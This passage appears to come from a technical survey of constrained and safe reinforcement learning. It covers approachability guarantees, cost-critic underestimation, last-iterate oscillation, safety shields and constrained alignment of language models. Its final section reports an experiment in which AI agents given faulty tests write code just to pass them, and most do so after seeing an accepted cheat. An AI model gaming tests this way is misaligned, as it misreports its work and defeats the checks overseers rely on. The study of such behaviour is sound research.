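In earlier models of corrupted processes, the adversary can act anywhere, but the regret bounds grow with the total deviation from a fixed process. If even one step is adversarial in every episode, these bounds allow regret proportional to the number of episodes.

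These hardness results all concern regret against the best policy in hindsight. Yu and colleagues avoid them by listing in advance every action the opponent can take and guaranteeing only what the learner could secure against the worst opponent. An operator can therefore still get a Blackwell guarantee if the possible changes can be described as a manageable list of opponent actions and the limits are loose enough to be met in the worst case.

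### Staying within the limits while learning

ApproPO returns a mixed policy that nearly meets the constraints, but the policies it tries along the way may break them badly. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for problems with several rewards and several constraints. With high probability, every policy the algorithm runs during learning meets every constraint.

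The guarantee requires finitely many states and actions and a process whose rules are unknown but fixed. The learner must also start with a policy that meets every constraint with a margin, and must know that policy's expected costs. Li and colleagues suggest that a cautious rule-based controller could serve as this starting policy for a self-driving car.

The algorithm uses optimistic estimates of the rewards, which encourage exploration, and pessimistic estimates of the costs. The margin lets it try new policies. In the conversation example, suppose the only constraint is the limit of 0.1 on harm. The assistant knows that refusing every follow-up is safe, but it doesn't know the share of hostile users. Answering everything could cause harm in every conversation, so at first the assistant can use that policy at most 10% of the time. If it later estimates from its data that between 15% and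 25% of users are hostile, it can raise this to 40%. If it knew that the share was exactly 20%, it could raise this to 50%.

When rewards conflict, the operator gives each one a weight. The algorithm then minimises a smoothed version of the largest weighted shortfall, where a shortfall is how far a reward falls below the highest value any safe policy could give it. A safe policy is optimal for some choice of weights if no other safe policy improves one reward without lowering another. After $T$ episodes, the returned policy's objective value is within order $1/\sqrt T$ of the minimum. A second version explores before the operator sets the weights, then computes a policy for any weights without collecting more data.

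The learner doesn't need all of the prior knowledge. If it knows a safe policy but not its costs, it can estimate them cautiously and, with high probability, still never run an unsafe policy. If it knows neither, it must first find a safe policy, and its total violation stays below a bound that doesn't grow with the number of episodes.

"Zero violation" here means that each policy's expected costs stay within the limits. The limits can cover a whole episode or a single step, but either way they apply to an average over the randomness in the process, so individual conversations can still do harm.

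## What function approximation does to the guarantee

ApproPO's guarantee depends on a reinforcement learner that finds a nearly optimal policy for any multipliers, accurate estimates of each policy's costs, and an operator who deploys the whole mixture of policies. All three are achievable when the states fit in a small table. Most practical problems have far too many states for a table, so engineers use function approximation, where a formula with adjustable parameters, usually a neural network, represents a policy or a cost.

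### An error that more rounds do not remove

In ApproPO's bound, the oracle's shortfall $\varepsilon_0$ and the estimation error $\varepsilon_1$ add $\varepsilon_0 + 2\varepsilon_1$, no matter how many rounds are run. For example, if $B = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy's total cost can be as high as 100. If the network always comes within 2 of the best total reward and the cost estimates are accurate to within 1, these errors add 4 to the bound.

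| Rounds | Shrinking term | Floor | Bound on the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.1 | 4 | 14.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 4 | 5.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 4 | 4.10 |

The actual distance may be smaller than the floor, but approximation error can keep it above zero. Suppose the limit on total harm is 10, the safest policy causes exactly 10, and the network always returns a policy that causes 12. Every mixture of the returned policies also causes 12, so the excess of 2 never goes away.

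The operator can compensate for the floor by training with a tighter limit, as long as some policy can meet it. With a floor of 4, for example, training with a limit of 6 guarantees total harm of at most 10 in the long run. The operator has to know the floor to do this, and so needs reliable upper bounds on $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_1$.

### Certifying a trained network

Nobody has a general way to certify $\varepsilon_0$ for a deep network, because $\varepsilon_0$ compares the trained policy with the best one available, which is unknown. *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (2025) proves that with finitely many states and actions, a learner can get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy using on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. But this method has to visit every state, which is impossible when the states are conversations.

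*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two reasons a trained network may fall short. The best policy the network can represent may be far from the ideal one, and gradient training may not find even that policy. In ApproPO's bound, imperfect training increases $\varepsilon_0$. The network's limited range of policies increases the smallest distance that any mixture of them can achieve, which raises the bound even if training is perfect. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), deep reinforcement learning also relies on heuristics to explore, and guaranteeing stability, safety and efficient learning together is still an open problem.

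An operator can check whether a fixed mixed policy meets a cost limit without knowing how far the policy is from optimal. By a standard bound on sample averages, running the policy for about 18,400 episodes is enough to estimate a total cost between 0 and 100 to within 1, with 95% confidence. If the estimate is at least 1 below the limit, the operator can have the same confidence that the policy meets the limit.

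A failed test is harder to interpret. In the feasibility version of ApproPO, Miryoosefi and colleagues stop training each policy once its average reward over recent episodes is high enough. If this takes too long, they declare the problem "empirically infeasible". The limits may really be infeasible, or training may have failed to produce a policy that meets them.

### Learned cost estimates

A learned cost model that understates harm causes the same problem as the faulty harm monitor, and more training against it doesn't help. In the earlier conversation example, answering everything causes average harm of 0.2, refusing every follow-up causes none, and the limit is 0.1. Suppose a learned cost model detects only 60% of the harm, so it scores answering everything at 0.12. An assistant that refuses as little as the limit allows will answer everything five sixths of the time, so its estimated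 harm is 0.1 but its true harm is 0.167.

Even if cost estimates are right on average, the estimate for the action a policy chooses can be too low. Suppose ten actions all have a true future cost of 1, and each estimate is either 0.8 or 1.2, independently and with equal probability. If the policy picks the action with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be 0.8 unless all ten are 1.2, which happens about once in 1,000 times. If the limit is 0.9, the chosen action's estimate will almost always be within the limit, even though its true cost is above it.

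This happens in practice with cost critics, the networks that predict future costs during training. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared critics' predictions with average costs over 1,000 episodes. It tested two common methods: CPO, which limits the size of each policy update, and PID Lagrangian, which adjusts a multiplier. The critics in both methods consistently underestimated costs in several environments. These errors can also accumulate, because a critic learns the cost of one state partly from its own estimate for the next state.

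Errors in reward estimates matter less than errors in cost estimates. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that a reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, whereas an underestimate of cost can make an unsafe policy look acceptable. If every reward and cost estimate is too low by 0.2, the action with the highest estimated reward stays the same, but the cost limit is in effect 0.2 looser.

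One remedy is to train several critics and use a cautious upper estimate, such as their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes this after finding severe underestimation and poor constraint satisfaction in SAC-Lag, a standard multiplier method. The extra caution rules out some safe policies. The method also depends on disagreement between the critics, so it may not help with a kind of harm missing from all their training data.

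Gao and colleagues instead store unsafe states that the learner has visited and add an extra cost to similar states. They tested this method, called MICE, on four navigation tasks and four simulated running tasks with speed limits, using six random seeds and ten million training steps. In the running tasks, average cost stayed within its limit throughout training. Adding a constant to every cost estimate worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

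Their proof that the cost estimates converge assumes a finite problem with its values stored in a table, so it doesn't cover the networks in these experiments. They also bound the violation after a single policy update, but the bound contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

Exploration causes violations too. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, attribute violations in methods that reuse old data partly to biased cost estimates and partly to exploration that ignores costs. Their method also limits constraint costs during exploration.

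Even recent theory for safe training does not guarantee zero violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a bound that holds with high probability: violations during training stay below the sum of the estimator's bias and a sampling error. More episodes reduce the sampling error but not the bias. If the starting policy is unsafe, the violation declines only to the same bound.

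### Averaging policies and averaging weights

ApproPO's proof uses the fact that a mixed policy's expected costs are the average of its members' costs. This also holds when the policies are neural networks, provided the operator keeps every network and picks one at random before each episode. Storing 10,000 of the 8,704-parameter networks that Miryoosefi and colleagues used would take about 87 million numbers, but with a billion parameters per network it would take ten trillion.

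Averaging the networks' weights would save this memory, but it can produce a completely different policy. For example, suppose a tiny network receives a suspicion score $x$, which is 5 for hostile requests and −5 for harmless ones. One of its two hidden units outputs $x$ when $x$ is positive, the other outputs $-x$ when $x$ is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise. The network's final output is the first unit's value minus the second's, which equals $x$. If the assistant refuses with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$, it handles more than 99% of requests correctly.

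A second network with the same two units in the opposite order behaves identically, but each of its weights is the negative of the corresponding weight in the first network. Averaging the two networks makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every request and the assistant answers half of them at random. Averaging works better when the networks' weights are close together, because small changes in weights change the output roughly linearly.

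With a table of states, a mixture can be converted exactly into a single policy. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) does this by averaging how often the policies take each action in each state. The average must account for how often each policy reaches that state. In the conversation example, suppose the mixture uses "answer both" half the time and "refuse the first" the other half. The equivalent single policy answers the first request half the time and answers every follow-up, because only "answer both" reaches a follow-up.

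Training a network to imitate the mixture's recorded choices would approximate this conversion. Imitation errors would affect the costs, so the operator would have to test the new network separately.

### Why the last policy can fail

Engineers usually deploy the last network from training, but the guarantee covers the mixture. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two actions. The first earns a reward of 1 and a safety score of 0, and the second earns a reward of 0 and a safety score of 1. The average safety score must be at least 0.7, so the best policy plays the first action 30% of the time.

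With a multiplier $\lambda$ on safety, the first action is worth 1 and the second is worth $\lambda$. An exact best-response oracle therefore plays the first action when $\lambda$ is below 1 and the second when $\lambda$ is above 1. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.07 after the first action and falls by 0.03 after the second. Starting at 0.985, the multiplier goes through the following cycle.

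| Round | Multiplier | Action | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.985 | First | 0 |
| 2 | 1.055 | Second | 1 |
| 3 | 1.025 | Second | 1 |
| 4 | 0.995 | First | 0 |
| 5 | 1.065 | Second | 1 |
| 6 | 1.035 | Second | 1 |
| 7 | 1.005 | Second | 1 |
| 8 | 0.975 | First | 0 |
| 9 | 1.045 | Second | 1 |
| 10 | 1.015 | Second | 1 |

The multiplier then returns to 0.985. Over the ten rounds, the average reward is 0.3 and the average safety score is 0.7, as they should be. But each policy either misses the safety requirement by 0.7 or earns no reward. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 1, but the policy still switches between these two extremes. Lu and colleagues found that a common method that changes the policy gradually also oscillates on this problem.

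One remedy is to reward the policy slightly for being random. Lu and colleagues add $\tau$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities. In this example, the best reply then plays the first action with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{(\lambda-1)/\tau}}.$$

This probability changes smoothly with the multiplier, so both can settle. With $\tau = 0.01$, the policy plays the first action 30% of the time when $\lambda \approx 1.0085$. The step size has to be below about 0.095, or the multiplier keeps overshooting 1.0085.

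Lu and colleagues also shrink the multiplier slightly at each update, which speeds up convergence but introduces a small error. With their settings, the safety score settles at about 0.69. In general, their method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ policy updates to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ in the final policy, or about ten million for an error of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof covers tables and policies based on a linear combination of fixed features, but not deep networks. The features must be accurate to order $\varepsilon^4$, which is $10^{-8}$ for an error of 0.01.

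Other remedies change how the multiplier moves. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) tests an "optimistic" method that almost eliminates the oscillation, and its final policy meets the constraint, unlike an ordinary method's. PID Lagrangian methods also respond to the current violation and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more general controller that estimates disturbances, and reports up to 74% fewer violations in simulated tasks.

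Some methods use a network to give every state its own multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training this network by ordinary gradient ascent doesn't reproduce the multiplier rule, because changing its parameters for one state also changes other states' multipliers. The network may then penalise safe states near a hazard, and the oscillations can get worse.

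### Guarantees that allow for approximation

If the learner can only find approximately best actions, it may have to accept a larger target set. *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* studies repeated games where the actions are hard to search, such as all the round trips through a list of cities. For any non-negative weights on the costs, the learner has a subroutine that finds an action whose weighted cost is at most $\alpha$ times the minimum.

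The target should be expanded to include every payoff that is at least as good as some point in the original set multiplied by $\alpha$. Multiplying the set by $\alpha$ alone can fail. Suppose the learner picks a first cost between 1 and $\alpha$, the second cost is always 1, and the target is the single point $(1, 1)$. A subroutine that always returns $\alpha$ satisfies its guarantee, but the resulting payoff, $(\alpha, 1)$, is neither the original target nor the scaled target $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The expanded target includes $(\alpha, 1)$ because neither cost is above $\alpha$.

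If the original target set is approachable, the learner can approach this larger set at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt T$. In each round, the algorithm computes a point that is safe in the current direction but may not be an available action. It also finds an available action that is no larger than this point in any coordinate. Since the costs are non-negative and linear in the action, the available action's cost is no higher than the point's.

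With a ratio of 1.2, limits of 1/4 rise to 0.3. If the adversary's worst choice is also hard to find, and another subroutine finds only 90% of the maximum, the limits rise to 0.333. Running $T$ rounds takes on the order of $T^2$ calls to the subroutine, or $T^3$ if both sides' actions are hard to search.

Scaling a limit of zero leaves it at zero, so the subroutine has to find a zero-cost action whenever one exists. More generally, the theorem requires a proven approximation ratio for every non-negative weighting. Such ratios are known for some combinatorial problems, but none is known for training deep networks.

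Another guarantee covers continuous states, such as temperatures. Mannor and Shimkin's earlier method updates its direction whenever the process returns to a reference state, but a continuous process may never return to exactly the same temperature. In *An Online Multi-Objective Policy Gradient for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Misra, Wisniewski and Bujorianu instead update the direction when the process returns to a set of states, after at least $L_{\min}$ steps. They keep the policy fixed between returns, and they replace Mannor and Shimkin's separate learner for each direction with a single actor-critic learner, which trains a policy and a value estimate together.

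The long-run distance to the target set is at most

$$\limsup_{n}\Delta_n + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + 2R_{\max}\limsup_{n}\|\lambda_n-\lambda_n^*\| + \frac{H_C}{L_{\min}}.$$

Here $\Delta_n$ is the policy's shortfall from the best one in its class for the current direction, much like $\varepsilon_0$ in ApproPO's bound. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ measures how far the class falls short of Blackwell's condition. The next term is the error from using a direction $\lambda_n$ that lags behind the correct one, $\lambda_n^*$, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the length of a payoff vector. The last term is there because each stretch may end in a different state from the one it started in, and it shrinks as the minimum stretch length increases.

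The bound holds against any adversary strategy, but it doesn't show that $\Delta_n$ becomes small. The theorem also assumes that the process tends to return to the chosen set under every policy and every disturbance, so it doesn't cover permanent damage. Nor does it cover deep networks, because the policies use fixed features and a finite list of actions.

Misra and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 50-square-metre room with adversarial weather and occupancy. The limits were 0.5 degrees for the average departure from a comfortable temperature range, 0.03 for a similar humidity measure, and €0.20 an hour for energy. The table shows averages over 12 runs after 180 simulated days. The distances give extra weight to energy and humidity.

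| Method | Distance to target set | Temperature | Humidity | Energy (€/hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misra and colleagues' method | 0.064 | 0.524 | 0.029 | 0.207 |
| Fixed equal weights | 0.116 | 0.612 | 0.020 | 0.195 |
| Mannor and Shimkin's method, 15 learners | 0.209 | 0.658 | 0.036 | 0.209 |
| Multiplier method | 0.316 | 0.804 | 0.012 | 0.201 |

The new method came closest but slightly exceeded two of the limits. Mannor and Shimkin's method was at a disadvantage because it divided the same amount of experience among its 15 learners. During another test, the researchers tightened the comfort and humidity limits and loosened the energy limit. The distance then fell for a while before levelling off above zero, which they attribute to the limited policy class.

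### Violations under new conditions

Even an accurate test in training doesn't show that a policy is safe in a different environment. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used eight safe reinforcement learning methods to train policies that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients. They trained each policy on one patient and tested it on nine others from the same simulator, whose bodies responded differently to insulin and food. Each policy had to keep blood glucose in a healthy range more than 80% of the time and a clinical risk index below 5.

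| Method | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

On average, seven of the eight methods met both requirements on the training patient and missed both on new ones. The eighth, PCPO, had already failed in training. This is a severe test because the methods learned from a single patient, and training on a more varied group might have narrowed the gap.

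*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends monitoring deployed policies and having a cautious fallback, because constrained training alone doesn't ensure safety after deployment. Kwon and colleagues tried a safeguard of this kind, a "shield" that predicts how each likely action would affect the patient's glucose over the next two hours and lowers the probability of risky ones. Among patients with type 2 diabetes using insulin pumps, the shield raised PPO-Lag's time in range from 78.8% to 93.0% and lowered its risk index to 2.70, meeting both requirements.

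The shield has its own guarantee, which depends on how accurate its predictions are. It rejects actions whose predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL, which is 10 above the clinical limit. If the prediction is too high by at most 10 mg/dL with 95% probability, an action that passes keeps glucose above the clinical limit with at least 95% probability. In the experiments, though, the shield made risky actions less likely rather than ruling them out, and it switched off its predictions when glucose was between 60 and 80. It also gave PCPO little benefit, and for patients without pumps it made glucose levels more variable under three of the eight methods.

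## Constrained training and use of language models

Engineers can also use multipliers to train language models. The prompt is the state, and a complete response is the action. The policy is the network, which assigns a probability to every possible response. The main difference from earlier examples is that other networks estimate the rewards and costs from people's judgements, whereas a table or simulator supplied them before.

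### Separate models for helpfulness and harm

Training from human feedback usually starts with a reference model that engineers have fine-tuned on example responses. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and engineers fit a reward model $R$ to these comparisons. The standard assumption is that people prefer response $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,y)-R(x,y'))}},$$

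where $x$ is the prompt. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the network to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference model.

Constrained training adds a cost model $C$ for harm. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, place several existing methods in one framework, including Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2024. With one reward and one cost, the problem is

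$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le b.$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. As in earlier methods, a multiplier enforces the limit $b$.

Comparisons alone can't determine whether a response is within the limit. They depend only on differences between costs, so adding 5 to every cost would leave the fit to the data unchanged but change which policies meet the limit. The cost model needs a fixed reference point, such as labels marking individual responses as safe or unsafe.

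### Where the match with approachability ends

The rewards and costs form a vector payoff, the multipliers give a direction, and the policy update takes the place of ApproPO's best-response oracle. But the prompts come from a fixed training distribution instead of an adversary. As with ApproPO, average harm can therefore exceed its limit if more users are hostile after release than in training.

The limit also lets safe responses to some prompts offset unsafe responses to others. Safe RLHF requires the expected cost to be below zero, and clearly safe responses have negative costs, so nine responses with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of almost 9.

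Because the costs are learned, a policy that meets the limit on the learned costs may still exceed it on the true ones. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy against the worst-case scoring function in a chosen set. Ordinary constrained training is the special case in which only the multipliers vary across the set. A set that also varies the costs would protect against a faulty cost model, provided the operator knows how large the model's errors can be. The convergence proof for the simpler of the paper's two algorithms requires the objective to be strongly concave in the uncertain parameters, so it does not cover ordinary constrained training, where the objective is linear in the multipliers.

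Finally, the operator usually deploys one network, while ApproPO's guarantee covers a mixture of all the policies from training.

### Making the last network converge

Li and colleagues address this last difference. In their small example, one of two responses earns a reward of 1, and the policy may give it at most 30% of the time. The reference model already gives it exactly 30% of the time, so the best policy is the reference model and the right multiplier is 1. Ordinary updates still circle this solution without converging to it, much as they do in the example from Lu and colleagues.

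Their optimistic method reduces the oscillation by predicting each side's next move. Each round has four steps:

1. Take a trial step with the policy, using the multiplier predicted in the previous round.
2. Take a trial step with the multiplier, using the policy predicted in the previous round.
3. Return to the policy from before step 1 and take the real step, using the multiplier from step 2.
4. Return to the multiplier from before step 2 and take the real step, using the policy from step 1.

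The optimistic method converges in the example, but whether the ordinary method also converges depends on the order of its updates. With the example's step sizes of 0.6, the ordinary method's small errors grow by about 2% per round if the policy and the multiplier are each updated using the other's old value. If the multiplier is updated using the new policy instead, the errors shrink by about 1.5% per round.

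If the algorithm could set each response's probability directly, the last policy and multiplier would provably converge to the optimum, and the bound on their error would shrink by a constant factor each round. The proof assumes strict feasibility, bounded rewards and a reference model that gives every response a probability of at least $p_{\min} > 0$. For neural networks, they are guaranteed to converge only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on the errors in each update and on $p_{\min}$. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ responses of 100 tokens, so $p_{\min}$ can be at most $10^{-450}$.

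The experiment used a simpler algorithm than the one in the theorem. Li and colleagues trained a reproduction of Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, using the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had released. They updated the policy with PPO, a common method that limits the size of each change, and applied optimism only to the multiplier. They updated the multiplier using $2g_t - g_{t-1}$, where $g_t$ is the current estimate of the constraint's value. For example, when the average excess falls from 0.16 to 0.10, the update uses 0.04.

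The researchers deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic method finished within the safety limit with competitive rewards, while the ordinary method's safety deteriorated. On about 3,000 test prompts, the optimistic method also scored better on helpfulness and safety. The experiment shows that optimism helps when the step sizes are too large, but it doesn't compare the optimistic method with a well-tuned ordinary one. Learned models did the scoring, so the scores don't reflect any harm that those models miss.

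### Projecting onto a target set

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use approachability more directly. They give each policy a list of average scores $z$, such as one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness, with higher scores better. Each score includes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The target set is

$$W = \Bigl\{z \ge 0 : \Bigl(\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^{\,p}\Bigr)^{1/p} \ge c\Bigr\}, \qquad p \le 1,$$

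where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. If $p=1$, the left side is an ordinary weighted average. Lower values of $p$ penalise uneven scores more, and in the limit $p=-\infty$ only the lowest score matters. With equal weights and $p = 0.5$, the scores (1, 0) count for no more than (0.25, 0.25).

Their theoretical algorithm builds on Yu and colleagues' method for Markov games. In each round, it finds the direction from the average scores so far to the nearest point of $W$, then trains a policy to maximise the scores weighted by that direction. After $T$ rounds, it returns the mixture of all the policies.

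With high probability, the mixture's distance to $W$ exceeds the smallest achievable distance by at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ and the second like $1/\sqrt M$, where $M$ is the number of human comparisons for each objective, so more rounds reduce only the first. The second can be very large if the comparisons cover some kinds of response poorly. The theorem assumes that each reward is a linear function of known features.

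Training a new language model in every round would take a lot of compute, so Xiong and Singh fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B separately for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, then combined the three models to generate text. They did this by multiplying the models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. Over seven rounds, they estimated the scores from 100 training samples, found the direction to $W$ and used the average of all the directions so far as the new weights.

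The theorem doesn't cover this version, because a single policy for the average direction can differ from a mixture of the policies for each direction. Also, with only seven rounds, the $1/\sqrt T$ term in the proof would be about 1.07 even for two scores between 0 and 1, which is larger than any of the distances they report for their method.

The table shows distances to the target set for harmlessness and helpfulness, with $p=0.5$ and $c=0.5$. Each column uses a different weight on harmlessness, and the remaining weight is on helpfulness.

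| Method | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.7 | Weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and Singh | 0.229 | 0.051 | 0.015 | 0.067 | 0.184 |
| Averaging the networks' weights | 0.971 | 0.666 | 0.078 | 0.707 | 1.153 |
| Combining probabilities with fixed weights | 0.808 | 0.079 | 0.103 | 0.800 | 1.137 |
| Training on the combined reward | 0.555 | 1.459 | 1.314 | 1.004 | 1.526 |

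For harmlessness and humour, the advantage of Xiong and Singh's method was often tiny. With equal weights, its distance was 0.720, compared with 0.723 for fixed weights. Results were mixed when only the lowest score mattered. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the method's lower score was 0.034, compared with −0.135 for max-min RLHF, which trains directly to raise the lowest reward. It did worse than max-min RLHF on harmlessness and humour, at 1.097 compared with 1.146.

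*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) surveys this work and concludes that the guarantee "does not transfer intact to deployed systems". Paxton's reasons are that real systems train a non-convex neural policy with an approximate value function, and that most developers don't use approachability algorithms. The conclusion is right, but the obstacles are the approximation errors in ApproPO's bound and the use of one network instead of a mixture of networks. Non-convexity in the network's parameters isn't a problem in itself, since the bound also covers such mixtures.

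The survey gets some details wrong. It calls the half-space condition "response-satisfiable", a term Abernethy and colleagues use for the condition about replies. The two conditions are equivalent for closed convex sets, so the theorem is still correct. The survey also places Xiong and Singh's paper within the max-min RLHF framework, which is one of the methods they compare against, and cites the paper under a wrong title and first initial. Their target set is everything that meets a minimum combined score, but the survey describes it as the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no score can rise without another falling. Xiong and Singh's set is convex even when the frontier isn't.

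### Choosing among candidate replies

An operator who rents a model can't retrain it but can choose which of its replies to send. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) treats this choice as a game in which the assistant doesn't know whether the user is benign or hostile. The assistant is scored only on helpfulness if the user is benign, but is penalized for excess risk if the user is hostile.

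For each prompt, the method starts with several candidate replies and a safe fallback, such as a refusal. Let $M_i$ be how much more helpful reply $i$ is than the fallback, and $\Delta_i$ how much riskier. If the penalty is large enough, solving the game means choosing probabilities $\pi_i$ that solve

$$\max_\pi \sum_i \pi_i M_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \pi_i\Delta_i \le T,$$

where $T$ is the risk budget. The program then draws one reply with these probabilities.

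Suppose a detailed reply has helpfulness 1 and risk 0.8, a cautious one has helpfulness 0.4 and risk 0.1, and the fallback scores zero on both. With a risk budget of 0.3, the best choice is to send the detailed reply with probability 2/7 and the cautious one otherwise, which makes the expected risk exactly 0.3. But a user who sends the same prompt ten times has a 97% chance of getting the detailed reply at least once.

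If every risk score is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, reducing the budget by $2\varepsilon$ guarantees that the true expected risk stays within the original budget. In the example, if the scores can be off by up to 0.1, the reduced budget is 0.1, and the best choice is to send the cautious reply every time.

In the main experiments, each language model judged its own replies. The risk score was the logarithm of the probability that the model would answer "yes" when asked whether a reply was potentially harmful. Averaging logarithms can understate risk. Suppose the model assigns a 1% chance of harm to the fallback reply, 90% to a second reply and 0.01% to a third. An even mixture of the second and third has a lower average score than the fallback, so a budget of zero would allow it, even though its average chance of harm is 45%.

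Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tested five models on four benchmarks, and their method was best or tied for best in 14 of the 20 combinations. They tuned the budget on a small sample for each task. On three of the benchmarks, they used a smoothed version of the constraint, while the error guarantee applies to the strict version. The fourth benchmark, SORRY-Bench, has 440 unsafe requests, each with 16 existing replies that people have labelled. The table shows how often each method was expected to choose a reply that complied with the unsafe request.

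| Model | Safety Game | Best of six other selection rules |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.1% | 27.2% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 14.2% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.7% | 30.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.3% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.5% | 22.0% |

With GPT-OSS-20B, the best alternative rules almost always chose unhelpful refusals. The method did poorly with Llama-3.2-1B because the model's risk scores were unreliable. When a separate safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, supplied the scores, the method chose safe replies to 419 of the 440 requests. With the same scores, the best rule that rejected replies above a fixed risk threshold chose safe replies to 338.

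### A safety budget for every response

A limit on expected risk still lets some harmful replies through. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, instead require each response's total cost to stay within a budget $d$ with probability 1. Every token has a cost $c_t$ of zero or more, and the method tracks a scaled version of the remaining budget:

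$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the budget runs out, the response incurs an infinite penalty. A policy with any positive chance of overspending therefore has an infinite expected loss. It follows that an optimal policy with a finite expected loss stays within the budget almost surely, but for some prompts such a policy may not exist.

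In practice, their program, InferenceGuard, uses a large finite penalty. With a penalty of 1,000, one extra unit of reward offsets a 0.1% chance of exceeding the budget. The program samples several continuations and keeps the most promising. A small trained network can predict which continuations will finish within the budget.

Ji and colleagues tested this on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with a budget of 10. Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, stayed within the budget on 100% of prompts, compared with 91.04% for Alpaca-7B, which had none. Methods that used multipliers had reasonable average costs but exceeded the budget on individual responses more often.

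The theorem doesn't rule out the failures with Alpaca-7B, because it covers an exact optimal policy and the program searches only a limited number of continuations. A perfect test score wouldn't prove almost-sure safety either, since even 3,400 safe responses in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.09%, at 95% confidence. The researchers also used a learned cost model to judge which responses were safe, and they left jailbreak attempts to future work.

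### When agents see each other's violations

When language models work in teams, each agent's prompt may include other agents' work, so one violation can lead to more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, which counted as cheating, and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

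These are the results for gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model that Vaid used in most of the experiments:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No work by other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |

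The agents didn't need a teammate's example to start cheating. In teams whose shared record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when they saw this sentence. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

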